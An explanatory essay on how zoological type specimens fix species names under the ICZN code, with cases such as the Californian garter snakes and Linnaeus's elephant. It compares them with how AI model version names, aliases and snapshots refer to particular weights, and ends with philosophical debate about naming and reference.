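# Type specimens and AI model names: whether a version label can be fixed to a reference artifact, and what follows when the artifact is mislabelled

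## What are a type specimen and a model version, and how does each get its name?

A type specimen is a preserved animal, or part of one, to which zoologists have formally attached the name of a species. When they disagree about which animals the name covers, they go back to that specimen. A model version is a particular release of a trained AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Programmers use its name in software that calls the model, and researchers use it in papers that report tests of the model. Readers of those papers generally assume that the name refers to one fixed thing, which raises the question of whether a stored file could fix what a model's name refers to, as a specimen does for the name of a species.

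Zoologists name animals under the *International Code of Zoological Nomenclature*, whose fourth and current edition took effect in 2000. The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN, or the Commission) publishes the code and can suspend its rules in a particular case. Botanists and bacteriologists have their own codes, which differ in detail.

### How a species gets its name

A zoologist who has specimens of what looks like an undescribed species picks a name of two words in Latin letters, one for the genus (a group of related species) and one for the species itself. She publishes the name in a work that meets the code's conditions. Today she must also state explicitly that the species is new and include a description meant to distinguish the animal from others. In the same publication, she must fix the type and state which collection holds it or will hold it. ICZN's *Article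 72. General provisions* requires a fixed type for every species name proposed after 1999, except replacements for existing names.

No step in this procedure tests whether the species is really distinct. The ICZN describes the establishment of a name as "a bibliographic and quasi-legal process", rather than a scientific one of weighing alternatives. Deciding which animals belong together is classification, which zoologists revise when new evidence or arguments persuade them. Naming is separate and begins once someone has grouped the animals and wants a name for the group.

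The principle of typification connects the two jobs. Under ICZN's *Article 61. Principle of Typification*, the type provides "the objective standard of reference for the application of the name". In practice, a zoologist draws the boundary of a species using whatever biological evidence she trusts, then checks which type specimens fall within it. The species' valid name is the oldest usable name attached to any of those specimens.

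The code illustrates this with Australian parrots. Johann Friedrich Gmelin named *Psittacus elegans* in 1788, and John Gould named *Platycercus flaveolus* in 1837. Each name has its own type. If a zoologist considers the birds a single species of rosella, both types belong to that species, so the older name takes priority and the species is *Platycercus elegans*. She can still use Gould's name for a subspecies, *Platycercus elegans flaveolus*. A colleague who considers them two species uses both names at the level of species. The two may disagree about where to draw the line between kinds of rosella while agreeing on which specimen goes with which name.

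A type specimen does not have to be typical, despite the name. It may be a juvenile or an oddly coloured individual, and any part of an animal can serve as one. It only has to fall on one side of any boundary zoologists draw between taxa.

The code distinguishes several kinds of type, according to how and when a specimen acquired its role. The cone snail *Conus imperialis*, which Linnaeus named in 1758, can illustrate them all. Linnaeus cited specimens that earlier authors had described or illustrated, and there is evidence that he also knew two other shells, now in Uppsala and London, and recognised them as the same species. Because he singled out none of these specimens, they are syntypes, which jointly bear the name. If he had based the name on a single shell, that shell would be the holotype. Most authors now choose a holotype when they name a species.

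Syntypes can cause trouble if a later zoologist finds that they belong to more than one species. An author can prevent this trouble by publishing a choice of one syntype, say the Uppsala shell, as the lectotype. The Uppsala shell alone would then bear the name. If all the original shells were lost, an author could, under further conditions, designate another shell as a neotype. Otherwise, a type stays fixed unless the Commission sets it aside because it conflicts with the way people use the name.

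### Does a name change "only for error"?

The articles of the code only partly support the maxim that a species name may change "only for error".

The maxim fits spelling best. Under Article 32.5, later authors must correct a misspelled name if the original publication itself contains clear evidence that the error was inadvertent. In the code's example, an author says he is naming a species after Linnaeus but prints *ninnaei*, so later authors must write *linnaei*. Even this allowance is narrow, since faulty Latin does not count as an inadvertent error.

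A species' name can also change when someone finds an older one. Article 23 gives precedence to the oldest available name, so a name from a forgotten pamphlet can displace one in daily use. In such a case zoologists had overlooked a publication, not a fact about the animal. The code limits these changes. Zoologists keep the younger name if nobody has used the older one as valid since 1899 and if at least ten authors have used the younger one, in at least 25 works, over a span of ten years or more within the past fifty years. An older name can also take over when nobody has overlooked anything. When a zoologist merges two species, as with the rosellas, the merged species takes the older of the two names, even though competent people may disagree with her judgement that the two belong together.

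Two species may turn out to share a name, which the code forbids. Sometimes the later author failed to check for earlier uses, but a clash can also arise without carelessness when a species is moved to another genus. John Edward Gray named an Australian rat *leucopus* in 1867, in a genus where the name was free. When zoologists moved the rat into the genus *Mus*, its name became the same as that of an American mouse, which Constantine Rafinesque had named *Mus leucopus* in 1818. Edward Alston therefore renamed the rat *Mus terraereginae* in 1879. Zoologists have since moved the rat to *Rattus* and the mouse to *Peromyscus*, and both are called *leucopus* again.

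Of the reasons a species' name changes, a move to another genus is by far the least like correcting an error. The genus is half of the name, so every such move changes the name, and the ending of the species word may also have to change to agree in gender. Zoologists moved Gmelin's parrot from *Psittacus* to *Platycercus*, and they now write its author as "(Gmelin, 1788)", with brackets to show that he placed the bird in a different genus. Gmelin made no mistake by the standards of 1788, but later zoologists divided the parrots into more genera.

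Some plain errors, however, are not grounds for changing a name. Linnaeus called the greater bird-of-paradise *Paradisaea apoda*, "footless", because the skins that reached Europe had had their feet cut off. The bird has feet, but the name stands because Article 18 does not allow a name to be rejected for being inappropriate. The maxim is therefore right that nobody may change a name merely because it is misleading or ugly, but it is wrong to treat error as the only ground for a change. Most ordinary reasons are changes of opinion about classification or clashes between names.

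The type stays the same in all of these cases. Under Article 72, a replacement name keeps the type of the name it replaces, whatever specimens its author had in mind. When zoologists merge two species, each name keeps its own type.

### What a model name leads to

With AI models it is common for the words to stay the same while the thing behind them changes.

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model computes an output from an input. Engineers store the weights in files and can copy them exactly, which nobody can do with a shell. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Its weights take up about 511 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source software.

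The company that makes a model names it by choosing a string of characters and entering it in its own systems. Each company follows its own conventions, with no shared naming code, no requirement to publish a description and no rule of priority. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes recent identifiers as the word "claude", a name and a version number, as in `claude-fable-5-2`. DeepSeek adds the month and day to the names of some of its releases.

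These strings serve different purposes, and a string's form does not reliably show which purpose it serves. Some identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, and are meant never to point to anything else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version" so that behaviour stays consistent. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a new snapshot. Google attaches the alias `gemini-flash-latest` to the newest release of its Flash model and promises two weeks' notice by email before each switch.

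An alias need not contain a word like "latest". According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, `gpt-5.6` is an alias that routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Anthropic's aliases and snapshots can have almost identical names. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that its newer identifiers without dates are moving pointers. Requests for a numbered version can also be redirected. Google has sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash` since 8 October 2026.

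A family name, such as "Claude" or "GPT-6", covers a whole product line. The closest equivalent in zoology is a genus name. Within the Claude family, Anthropic's *Models overview* describes a data field that groups versions into lines, so Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both come under `opus`. If someone writes "we tested Claude", a reader cannot tell from the family name which weights they tested.

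Callers reach a model at an endpoint, an address at which one company serves it. The same model may have several. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists two for that model within Amazon's cloud alone, and Anthropic runs its own. (OpenAI also uses the word for the separate paths at one address, such as the path for generating images.)

Suppose that in late November 2026 a programmer's software sends a question to DeepSeek's endpoint, with the model field set to `deepseek-flash` and the reasoning effort field set to `high`. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

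DeepSeek's servers first look up the model name given in a request. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, `deepseek-flash` is an alias. It pointed to the launch version of V4.1 Flash from 10 September until 17 October, when DeepSeek moved it to a snapshot called DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. Callers did not have to change anything, and those who did not follow announcements would have had no reason to notice. For now, requests that use `deepseek-v4-flash`, the name of a retired model, also go to V4.1 Flash. An older alias, `deepseek-chat`, pointed to at least ten different models between May 2024 and April 2026.

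The servers then format the question for the model, using a layout called a chat template or prompt encoding, and set the effort level. DeepSeek's own service converts `high` to 75 on a scale of 1 to 100, according to vLLM, while the open-source encoder for people who run the weights themselves converts it to 50. Two callers with the same weights and settings can therefore get answers of different length and quality.

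The model first uses its weights at this stage, to compute its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses only a small share of them for each token. The text may also pass through a filter on its way in and out. Since 13 November, DeepSeek has offered callers an optional safety check that reviews both the question and the answer and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk.

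The served system is the weights together with everything else that shapes the answer, including the numerical precision of the calculation, the chat template, any standing instructions from the provider (the system prompt), the filters and the routing. A provider can keep the weights fixed and change the rest. Anthropic undertakes not to update the weights behind an identifier, but warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the procedure for picking each next token) can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Two names can also differ mainly in these other components. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as sharing Fable 5's capabilities without the safety classifiers, which suggests but does not prove that their weights are identical.

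DeepSeek's October update is an unusually clear case of the opposite kind. The two releases have the same architecture, configuration and prompt encoding, and differ only in their weights. DeepSeek reported that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 31.2 to 42.3. A researcher who ran `deepseek-flash` in September and again in November would have measured two models under one name. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, she could download the September files and repeat her first test, as vLLM recommends for reproducing earlier results, but she would have to trust that DeepSeek's servers had been running the same files.

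### What "mislabelled" can mean

People use the word "mislabelled" for several different faults, and the remedies differ.

In the simplest case, the label is on the wrong object, as when a curator ties the tag reading "Type" to the neighbouring shell in the drawer. The name still belongs to the original shell, because the publication links the two, and under Article 72.4.7 a label is not necessarily evidence that a specimen is a type. The remedy is to find the right shell and move the tag. The equivalent for a model would be an engineer uploading the September weights under the October name, or a lookup table sending requests for one snapshot to another. The remedy is the same, provided that an independent record shows which weights the name was meant for.

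Sometimes the object is the right one but its record is wrong. The museum catalogue may give the wrong island, or the zoologist who first published the specimen may have mistaken it for a known species. Such mistakes do not disqualify a type. If an author bases a new species on animals that a predecessor had misidentified in print, those animals are still among the new species' types under the ICZN. Similarly, a company might release the intended model weights but misstate in the documentation when their training data ends. The company then has to correct the documentation but can keep the weights and the name.

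The hardest case is when people apply the name to something else. Suppose an author chose the Uppsala shell as the lectotype of *Conus imperialis*, and a specialist then found that it belonged to a different species from the one every shell collector calls by that name. The tag and the catalogue would both be correct, but collectors would be using the name for a species that does not include its type. Model names can drift in the same way. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the address that DeepSeek (2026) gave at the launch, which ends in "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash" with no date, still leads to the September weights. Somebody who writes "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" in November may well mean the October version, which the company's service now provides. Both files are correctly labelled. Zoologists who say that a type specimen has turned out to be the wrong species usually mean this third situation.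 Moving a tag or correcting a catalogue will not resolve it. Either people change how they use the name, or the Commission gives the name a different type.

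## What do zoologists do when a type specimen turns out to be the wrong species?

Unless the Commission intervenes, the name stays with the type specimen, and people have to change how they use it. The species they had been calling by that name takes its next oldest available name, or a new one if there is none. The species that includes the type may also change names, because if it already has another name, the older of the two has priority.

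Barry and Jennings (1998), in *Coluber infernalis Blainville, 1835 and Eutaenia sirtalis tetrataenia Cope in Yarrow, 1875*, recount how W. Fox reassigned the name of a North American garter snake in 1951. E. D. Cope named the subspecies *tetrataenia* in 1875 from two specimens labelled as coming from the Pit River in north-eastern California. In 1941 H. S. Fitch chose one of them as the lectotype and applied the name to the snakes of the Pit River and similar populations. He noticed that nobody since the original collector, J. S. Newberry, had found a snake there with the same red-striped pattern, but he could not explain why. Fox found snakes with that pattern on the San Francisco Peninsula. He also found expedition records showing that Newberry had stayed in San Francisco, collecting vigorously, while his companions travelled on to the Pit River. Fox therefore moved the name *tetrataenia*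 to the peninsula snakes and gave the inland ones a new name, *fitchi*.

Fitch had revived the name for the inland snakes only ten years earlier, which presumably limited the disruption. The same rule causes more disruption when people have used a name in one sense for a century, and the code has an exception for such cases.

### The exception in Article 75.6

Article 75.6, in ICZN's *Article 75. Neotypes*, covers cases where an author discovers that a type is "not in taxonomic accord with the prevailing usage of names". If the mismatch threatens the stability of names, or their use in the same sense everywhere, the author should keep to prevailing usage and ask the Commission to set the type aside and designate a neotype in its place. The code's example is *Aradus caucasicus*, a bug that Kolenati named in 1857. Kerzhner and Heiss discovered that its only existing type specimen belonged to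 another species, so following the specimen would have upset the names of both. In 1993 they proposed a neotype that would leave both names as they were, and the Commission agreed the next year.

A zoologist cannot make this exchange on her own. To designate an ordinary neotype, she must state an exceptional need for it, explain why she thinks the original is lost and how she tried to trace it, and show that the neotype is consistent with what is known of the original. An applicant under Article 75.6 cannot meet the last two requirements, because the original is in a museum and she wants a neotype that differs from it. Only the Commission can make the exchange for her, and AI companies have no comparable body above them.

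Article 75.5 covers types that nobody can identify. A fossil may be so worn that it could belong to any of several species, so zoologists cannot tell which species the name belongs to. If the uncertainty threatens stability, an author may ask the Commission to replace the type with a neotype. In 1993, for example, the Commission replaced the holotype of the fossil mollusc *Cycloceras laevigatum* because it lacked important diagnostic features. It did the same for a cone shell in ICZN's *Opinion 2394 (Case 3668)* (2017), but in ICZN's *Opinion 2491 (Case 3779)* (2023) it declined a similar request to replace the holotype of a fossil fish, *Petalodus hastingsii*.

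Under Article 75.8, if zoologists designate a neotype to replace a type believed lost and someone later finds the original, the original becomes the type again when the discovery is published, and the neotype loses its status. This happens automatically unless someone applies to the Commission and it rules that the neotype should stay. The Commission made such a ruling for the lizard *Sceloporus occidentalis*, replacing its rediscovered syntypes with a neotype, according to the Bulletin of Zoological Nomenclature (2003).

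### The garter snakes of California

Fox's arrangement went unchallenged for more than forty years. It applied the name *tetrataenia* to the San Francisco garter snake, an endangered subspecies confined to the peninsula, and *infernalis* to the California red-sided garter snake, found elsewhere along the coast. Henri de Blainville had named *infernalis* in 1835 from a single snake that Paolo Emilio Botta collected in 1827 or 1828. That snake, the holotype, is number 846 in the reptile collection of the natural history museum in Paris. Nobody knows where in California Botta caught it.

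In 1995 J. Boundy and D. A. Rossman compared the Paris snake's colour pattern with those of the Californian subspecies. They found it similar to *tetrataenia* and argued that it might have come from the San Francisco Peninsula, which was within reach of Botta's recorded collecting sites. If so, both names applied to the peninsula snake, and *infernalis* was forty years older. Boundy and Rossman proposed renaming the San Francisco garter snake *infernalis*, dropping the name *tetrataenia*, and moving the other coastal snakes into *concinnus*, a red-headed subspecies from the coast of Oregon.

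Barry and Jennings asked the Commission to prevent this. Their application, Case 3012, rested mainly on usage. They deposited a list of 127 publications since 1951 that used the name *tetrataenia*. Only about a quarter were technical, and the rest included field guides, newspaper articles, textbooks and legal documents, whose readers were unlikely to follow a dispute about a specimen in Paris. They also objected on biological grounds to merging the coastal snakes with *concinnus*, because the case for it rested solely on the coastal snakes' red heads and nobody had published a systematic re-evaluation to support it. Without that merger, the coastal subspecies would have had no name, because *infernalis* was the only one available for it.

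The proposed neotype was a male that Joseph Slevin caught at Pacific Grove, Monterey County, in May 1914. It was a good choice for settling an argument about geography because Pacific Grove is far enough from the San Francisco Peninsula to rule out confusion with *tetrataenia*. An illustrated description of the specimen had also appeared in 1918, and Fitch had used it in defining the subspecies in 1941.

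The Commission accepted the proposal by 19 votes to 2, with one abstention. More than four years after Barry and Jennings applied, ICZN's *Opinion 1961* (2000) set aside the Paris holotype, made Slevin's snake the neotype of *infernalis*, and placed both names on the Commission's official list.

Nobody had established that the holotype was the wrong subspecies. Barry and Jennings called this only "possible", and their application reports no test of the specimen beyond a comparison of colour patterns. Article 75.6, which was in force by the time the ruling appeared, refers to an author who "discovers" a mismatch, and the commissioners did not explain how sure an applicant has to be. They may have replaced a holotype that belonged to the right subspecies. There is still a practical case for replacing it, because its origin was unknown and any zoologist who found its colours persuasive could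 have reopened the question, whereas Slevin's snake came with an exact locality. Philosophers have since used the case to argue about what fixes the reference of a name.

During the voting period, Kathy Merk of the entomology department at the University of California, Davis, who had reviewed how name changes affect American conservation law, sent the Commission a comment. She wrote that the people who drafted the Endangered Species Act of 1973 had not imagined that a name could legitimately pass from one animal to another, and had made no provision for it. The government protects a species or subspecies by listing it, and the protection then "goes with the name" unless the listing identifies geographic populations. A transfer could therefore strip protection from the animal the government meant to protect and possibly give it to one that did not need it, and Merk could not see how anyone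 would correct this.

She warned of what might happen and did not report a case in which an animal had lost protection. Her warning applies to the garter snakes with one qualification. Boundy and Rossman proposed to replace the listed name, *tetrataenia*, rather than give it to a different snake. Their replacement was *infernalis*, a name that books had used for neighbouring snakes for half a century. An official looking up the listed animal would have had to know both that its name had changed and that the new name used to refer to those other snakes.

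### Linnaeus's elephant

The snake *infernalis* had a single type specimen, so zoologists had to either follow it or replace it. The Asian elephant had several, and zoologists solved the problem without the Commission.

Zoologists did not yet designate types when Linnaeus named *Elephas maximus* in 1758, so its syntypes include specimens he knew through other people's books. He cited a plate, published in 1734 by the Dutch apothecary Albertus Seba, of an elephant foetus in Seba's collection. The Swedish king and queen bought the foetus in 1752, and it is still kept in a jar of alcohol at the Swedish Museum of Natural History in Stockholm.

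Cappellini and colleagues (2014), in *Resolution of the type material of the Asian elephant, Elephas maximus*, examined a foetus that was one of the species' syntypes to find out what kind of elephant it was. More than 250 years in alcohol had destroyed most of its internal organs, but an X-ray showed that some bones remained. The team took small samples of rib and throat cartilage and analysed their DNA and proteins. At every protein site that distinguishes African from Asian elephants, the foetus matched the African bush elephant, *Loxodonta africana*, which belongs to a different genus from the Asian elephant.

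The researchers then looked for a better syntype. Linnaeus had also cited the English naturalist John Ray, who examined an elephant skeleton in Florence in 1664 and later published a detailed description. Ray and his travelling companion, Philip Skippon, both mentioned that some of its ribs and toes were wooden replacements. Those details led the team to a skeleton still on display in the University of Florence's natural history museum. Its DNA indicated an Asian elephant. The skeleton is almost certainly that of Hansken, a famous performing elephant whom Rembrandt drew. The Dutch East India Company shipped her from Ceylon in 1633, when she was three, and she died in Florence in 1655. The wear on the skeleton's molars fits an animal of about 25. Skippon had also heard that the elephant in Florence used to draw a sword with its trunk, which was one of Hansken's tricks.

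Cappellini and colleagues designated the Florence skeleton as the lectotype, which required nobody's permission. The code recommends giving great weight to accepted usage when choosing a lectotype. The foetus stopped being a name-bearing type, and the Asian elephant remained *Elephas maximus*.

*Of elephants and errors* (Witteveen and Müller-Wille, 2020) argues that Linnaeus made an error of classification, rather than naming, by putting two species into one. Several of the other works he cited plainly describe African elephants, and Witteveen and Müller-Wille think he probably knew where the foetus came from. He seems to have thought all elephants were one species, and on that view an African foetus was a good example of it. News reports had instead presented the episode as the correction of a blunder, in which Linnaeus picked an African animal as the type of the Asian species.

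They add that he could not have made the error even if he had used types in the modern way. Whatever specimen he designated would have belonged to *Elephas maximus* by virtue of being its type. Had he chosen the foetus, *Elephas maximus* would have been the name of the African elephant, and the people in error would have been the later zoologists who used it for the Asian one. The wording of Article 75.6 fits this reasoning quite well, since it describes a type as out of accord with usage, not as an example of the wrong species. (In the *Aradus* example, however, the code does speak of a type that was "a specimen of another species".)

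Witteveen and Müller-Wille also doubt that the laboratory work settled anything about the name. The text beside Seba's plate of 1734 already described the foetus as African, as did the catalogue for the auction where the Swedish royal couple bought it. Curators in Stockholm in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries thought so too. In 1942 Henry Fairfield Osborn, after consulting one of those curators, concluded in print that Linnaeus had combined the two species and had mainly meant the elephant of Ceylon. Taxonomists could choose the Florence skeleton as the lectotype because it was a better candidate, without proving beyond doubt that the foetus was African.

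The taxonomist Alain Dubois and his colleagues were harsher, complaining in 2014 that the study had solved a "phantom" problem to promote molecular techniques. Witteveen and Müller-Wille find this a little too brusque, and they seem right. Mammal specialists already agreed on what *Elephas maximus* meant, but until 2014 the name was not tied to a single specimen, and a later dispute over how to divide the elephants could have exposed the ambiguity. Choosing a lectotype removed that ambiguity. The DNA contributed less; when the team replied to its critics, it defended the skeleton's Sri Lankan origin from the written records alone.

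### When the Commission refuses

An application under Article 75.6 may fail even when specialists agree that the supposed type conflicts with how the name is used. Cecalupo and Robba (2011), in *Murex tubercularis Montagu, 1803 (currently Cerithiopsis tubercularis; Mollusca, Gastropoda, CERITHIOPSIDAE)*, asked the Commission to save the name of a small brown sea snail. George Montagu had described it briefly in 1803, without an illustration. His original material in an Exeter museum consisted of two shells glued to a piece of paper, one reddish-brown and one whitish. In 1978 B. A. Marshall designated the whitish shell as the lectotype.

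Specialists identify these snails largely by the protoconch, the tiny larval shell that remains at the tip of the adult one. The whitish shell's protoconch did not match that of the species to which most authors applied the name. It did not match Marshall's description well either, and most of it had apparently broken off since he examined it, so Cecalupo and Robba could not be sure which specimen he had described. The reddish-brown shell otherwise fitted prevailing usage but had lost its protoconch. Cecalupo and Robba therefore proposed a better-preserved shell in London as the neotype. It was a "possible" syntype because its label resembled those on other material thought to be Montagu's.

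The Commission refused by 21 votes to 3, and ICZN's *Opinion 2329 (Case 3532)* (2014) includes several members' reasons. Gary Rosenberg and Philippe Bouchet pointed out that the whitish shell had probably never been a type. It appeared to be a white variety that Montagu mentioned only in 1808, five years after he published the name. Since a lectotype has to be one of the syntypes, Marshall's choice was invalid and there was nothing to set aside. In Bouchet's view, any zoologist could designate a neotype without the Commission's help.

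Other members objected to the proposed neotype. The name may cover several species that look almost alike, and an old dry shell would not help tell them apart. Peter Ng wanted a specimen with fresh colours and preferably with tissue suitable for molecular analysis. Miguel Alonso-Zarazaga thought that nobody should bring the case back without the necessary anatomical and genetic work. Junichi Kojima asked why the name deserved protection, as the applicants had not shown that the snail mattered to anyone except specialists. Established usage was not enough to win the case, because the members who explained their votes also wanted a genuine obstacle in the rules, a neotype that would end the confusion, and a reason to protect the name.

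Refusals are a minority, but they are not rare. The titles in ICZN's *Opinions 2301–2400* record at least nine neotypes that the Commission designated between 2012 and 2017, for various reasons, and at least two requests that it turned down, one for the snail and one for a fossil relative of the elephants. In 2017 it also refused to replace the holotype of a fossil whale, according to ICZN. In ICZN's *Opinion 2515 (Case 3829)* (2024), the Commission declined to designate a neotype to conserve the usage of the fossil sea cow genus name *Halitherium*.

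### When the Commission changes its mind

A neotype that the Commission has approved may not be permanent either. An example is *Thamnophis sirtalis*, the species that includes both of the Californian garter snakes.

Linnaeus named *Coluber sirtalis* in 1758 from a snake that Peter Kalm had collected in Canada. The specimen does not survive, but Linnaeus's description gives the number of scales along its belly and tail. In 1827 Richard Harlan tentatively applied the name to the common garter snake, and later authors followed him for over a century without checking the original description. In 1948 L. M. Klauber showed that the scale counts fit the ribbon snake instead. Under the ordinary rules, *sirtalis* would have moved to the ribbon snake, and the common garter snake would have needed another name.

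Karl Schmidt and Roger Conant asked the Commission to preserve the familiar usage of the name. They polled American herpetologists (specialists in reptiles and amphibians) and found 25 in favour and three against. One of the three, Klauber, then wrote that he too wanted to keep the familiar usage, now that the Commission had the power to protect it.

Herndon Dowling disagreed. Some authors had already adopted Klauber's change, and in two journals since 1948 Dowling found *Thamnophis sirtalis* used for the garter snake in four papers, for the ribbon snake in three, and for an animal he could not identify in two more. He argued that reversing the change would add to the confusion. It would also tie the name of one snake to a description of another, so nobody could use Linnaeus's description to learn which snake *sirtalis* meant. He proposed suppressing the name and calling the garter snake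 *ordinatus*, another of Linnaeus's names, which undoubtedly belonged to it.

In *Opinion 385* (ICZN 1956), the Commission sided with Schmidt and Conant and directed zoologists to interpret *sirtalis* by reference to a neotype that the two men had selected from the city of Quebec. When zoologists divide a species into subspecies, the one that includes the type repeats the species name, so the Quebec snake determined which garter snakes were *Thamnophis sirtalis sirtalis*. In 1959, however, J. S. Bleakney used a different name, *pallidula*, for the subspecies that included the Quebec snake. Francis Cook applied to the Commission in 1963 to have the neotype removed, and revised his proposal after several colleagues objected.

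In *Opinion 771* (1966), the ICZN rejected its own neotype by 21 votes to 3. George Gaylord Simpson, who voted with the majority, wrote that the commissioners had "made fools of themselves" in 1956 by officially choosing "a place where the intended species does not in fact occur". He thought they should deal only with names.

W. D. L. Ride voted against withdrawing the neotype. He argued that it didn't matter whether Linnaeus's lost snake had come from Quebec, because the neotype undoubtedly had, and that one author's unusual choice of a subspecies name was no reason to discard a valid type. He also argued that if the Commission could withdraw types it had appointed and listed, zoologists could not rely on them to keep names stable. His objection has some force, since the Commission had introduced this neotype to end an argument, and the neotype had lasted ten years.

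The commissioners ruled that zoologists should interpret *sirtalis* from the description and locality Harlan published in 1827, in the work that first applied Linnaeus's name to the garter snake. They did not choose a replacement specimen.

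## Does a name follow its specimen or the way people use it?

Zoologists had called the red-sided garter snakes of the Californian coast *infernalis* for almost fifty years when the Commission replaced the name's type. The old type, a specimen in Paris, may have come from the San Francisco Peninsula, where a different subspecies lives. If so, did *infernalis* in 1990 refer to the coastal snakes, because zoologists used it for them, or to the peninsula snakes, because its type was one of them? Philosophers of biology disagree, partly because they disagree about how names in general come to refer to things.

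### Baptisms and borrowed names

Many philosophers once held description theories, which say that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions that competent speakers associate with it. These theories have trouble with ignorant speakers. Hansken was an elephant, but someone who overhears a museum guide mention her might think she was a Dutch admiral. If he asks when Hansken died, he is still asking about the elephant, although almost nothing he believes about Hansken is true of her.

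Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the causal theory of reference, which handles such cases better. Somebody first gives a thing a name, in an act philosophers call a baptism or dubbing. Other people pick up the name from that person and pass it on. They all refer to the thing originally named, whatever they believe about it, because a chain of borrowing leads back to the baptism. Michael Devitt, in *Type Specimens and Reference*, regards the borrowing as the revolutionary idea, since people already knew that babies and ships get their names at ceremonies.

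Kripke and Putnam explained much less about the baptism itself. A palaeontologist who points at a tyrannosaur skeleton and says a name could be naming the skeleton, the species or the genus. Philosophers call this the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as", because pointing doesn't settle whether she means the skeleton as an individual object or as an example of a species or genus. Zoologists avoid most of this problem by stating in print that they are naming a species, so their baptisms depend on words as well as on a specimen.

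Kripke also argued that names are rigid designators, meaning that a name refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. If Rembrandt had drawn a different elephant, "Hansken" would still refer to Hansken, whereas "the elephant Rembrandt drew" would refer to the other elephant, so only the name is rigid.

Zoological naming looks like a textbook example of the theory. In 1966, before Kripke and Putnam had published their accounts, the biologist Michael Ghiselin compared it to a christening. Jerzy Brzozowski's *The Nomenclatural Type Method in Biological Taxonomy and De Dicto Modality* quotes a later passage in which Ghiselin imagines officials taking a lock of hair from the person they name, attaching it to the certificate and filing it to establish who has the name. The philosopher David Hull wrote in 1982 that Kripke's account accurately describes how taxonomists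 introduce names. He added that such names "cannot change their reference", although we may discover that we were mistaken about what they refer to.

### Levine's puzzle

In 2001 Alex Levine noticed that Hull's view of type specimens seems to clash with a common view of organisms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every organism belongs to its species contingently, meaning that it could have failed to belong to it.
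2. A type specimen is an organism, or part of one.
3. So a type specimen belongs to its species contingently.
4. The name of a species goes with its type specimen, whatever species zoologists place the specimen in.
5. So a type specimen belongs to the species it names necessarily, meaning that it could not have failed to belong to it.

Steps 3 and 5 appear to contradict each other. One could say that the specimen belongs to its species contingently as an organism and necessarily as a type, but Levine thought this "merely codifies the contradiction without resolving it".

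Joseph LaPorte answered in 2003 that step 5 treats two different claims as one. The first is that this particular specimen must belong to this species, which would be a *de re* necessity (about the thing). The second is that whatever species bears a name must contain the type of that name, which is a *de dicto* necessity (about what someone says). Similarly, whoever wins a race must have finished ahead of the others, but the woman who won could have tripped and come last.

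Step 4 supports only the claim about the arrangement, which LaPorte accepted. He rejected the claim about the particular animal, because the species could have existed even if that specimen had never been born, and zoologists could have chosen another type for it. LaPorte can therefore accept both step 3 and step 4 without contradiction.

LaPorte also used the example of an imaginary dog, Rover, who is the type specimen of *Canis familiaris*. In a passage that Alisa Bokulich quotes in *Understanding Scientific Types*, he concluded that it is "a priori certain" that Rover belongs to the species. Anyone who knows that Rover is the type, and understands what a type is, can be sure of this without examining him. But Rover's membership is still contingent, because the species could have existed without him.

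Another way out is to deny premise 1. Kripke argued that Queen Elizabeth II could not have had different parents, because a child of other parents would have been somebody else. Devitt (2018), in *Individual essentialism in biology*, extends the idea, arguing that an organism's ancestry and the make-up of the fertilised egg it grew from are part of what makes it that very organism. He also thinks that an organism belongs to its species partly because of its history and partly because of its internal constitution. If both views are right, a garter snake could not have existed without belonging to the species it in fact belongs to.

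Many philosophers of biology would reject the second view, at least the part about internal constitution. Even if they accepted it, they would know only that the Paris snake could not have belonged to a different subspecies. They would still have to ask whether its subspecies was *infernalis*.

### Can a type belong to the wrong species?

Most of the later debate has been about a claim LaPorte accepted, that any species bearing a name must contain the name's type. Matthew Haber, in *How to misidentify a type specimen* (2012), used the garter snakes to argue that this is false. In his view, the Paris snake was the type of *infernalis* but belonged to *tetrataenia*, the peninsula subspecies. He concludes that the supposed necessity fails "in the actual world" whenever someone misidentifies a type. He treats the rule that a name follows its type as a default that a successful petition to the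 Commission can override.

Haber relies too heavily on the petition. He writes that once it succeeds, the type "no longer belongs to the species it formerly designated", as though the vote had changed which species the snake belonged to. Devitt, who agrees with Haber's conclusion, objects that the commissioners voted on how to use two names. They could not change which population a snake came from in the 1820s, or make it true that earlier zoologists had misidentified it.

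Joeri Witteveen replied to Haber in 2015 that the situation Haber described could not arise. He argued that a specimen belongs to the species it names because it is that species' type, so zoologists can discover only that they have been using the name for something else. The same argument clears Linnaeus of having misnamed the Asian elephant. In *Golden spikes, scientific types, and the ma(r)king of deep time*, Witteveen (2024) restates the argument as a difference between a name's valid designation, which the type fixes, and its prevailing usage.

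On this account, *infernalis* designated the peninsula snakes until 2000, and zoologists were mistaken about which snakes it named. When the Commission chose the Pacific Grove snake as the neotype, the name came to designate the coastal snakes. The Paris snake then stopped being an *infernalis*. It belonged to the peninsula population throughout, but the Commission changed what that population was called. For Witteveen, a type specimen necessarily belongs to the taxon whose name it fixes, but the Commission can replace it with another type.

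Witteveen went too far in 2015 when he wrote that there is "no sense" in which types belong contingently to the species they name. Devitt points out that Witteveen supported this with the claim about names and types, which does not rule out LaPorte's point that a particular specimen might never have been born. Witteveen's reply to Haber does not depend on this mistake.

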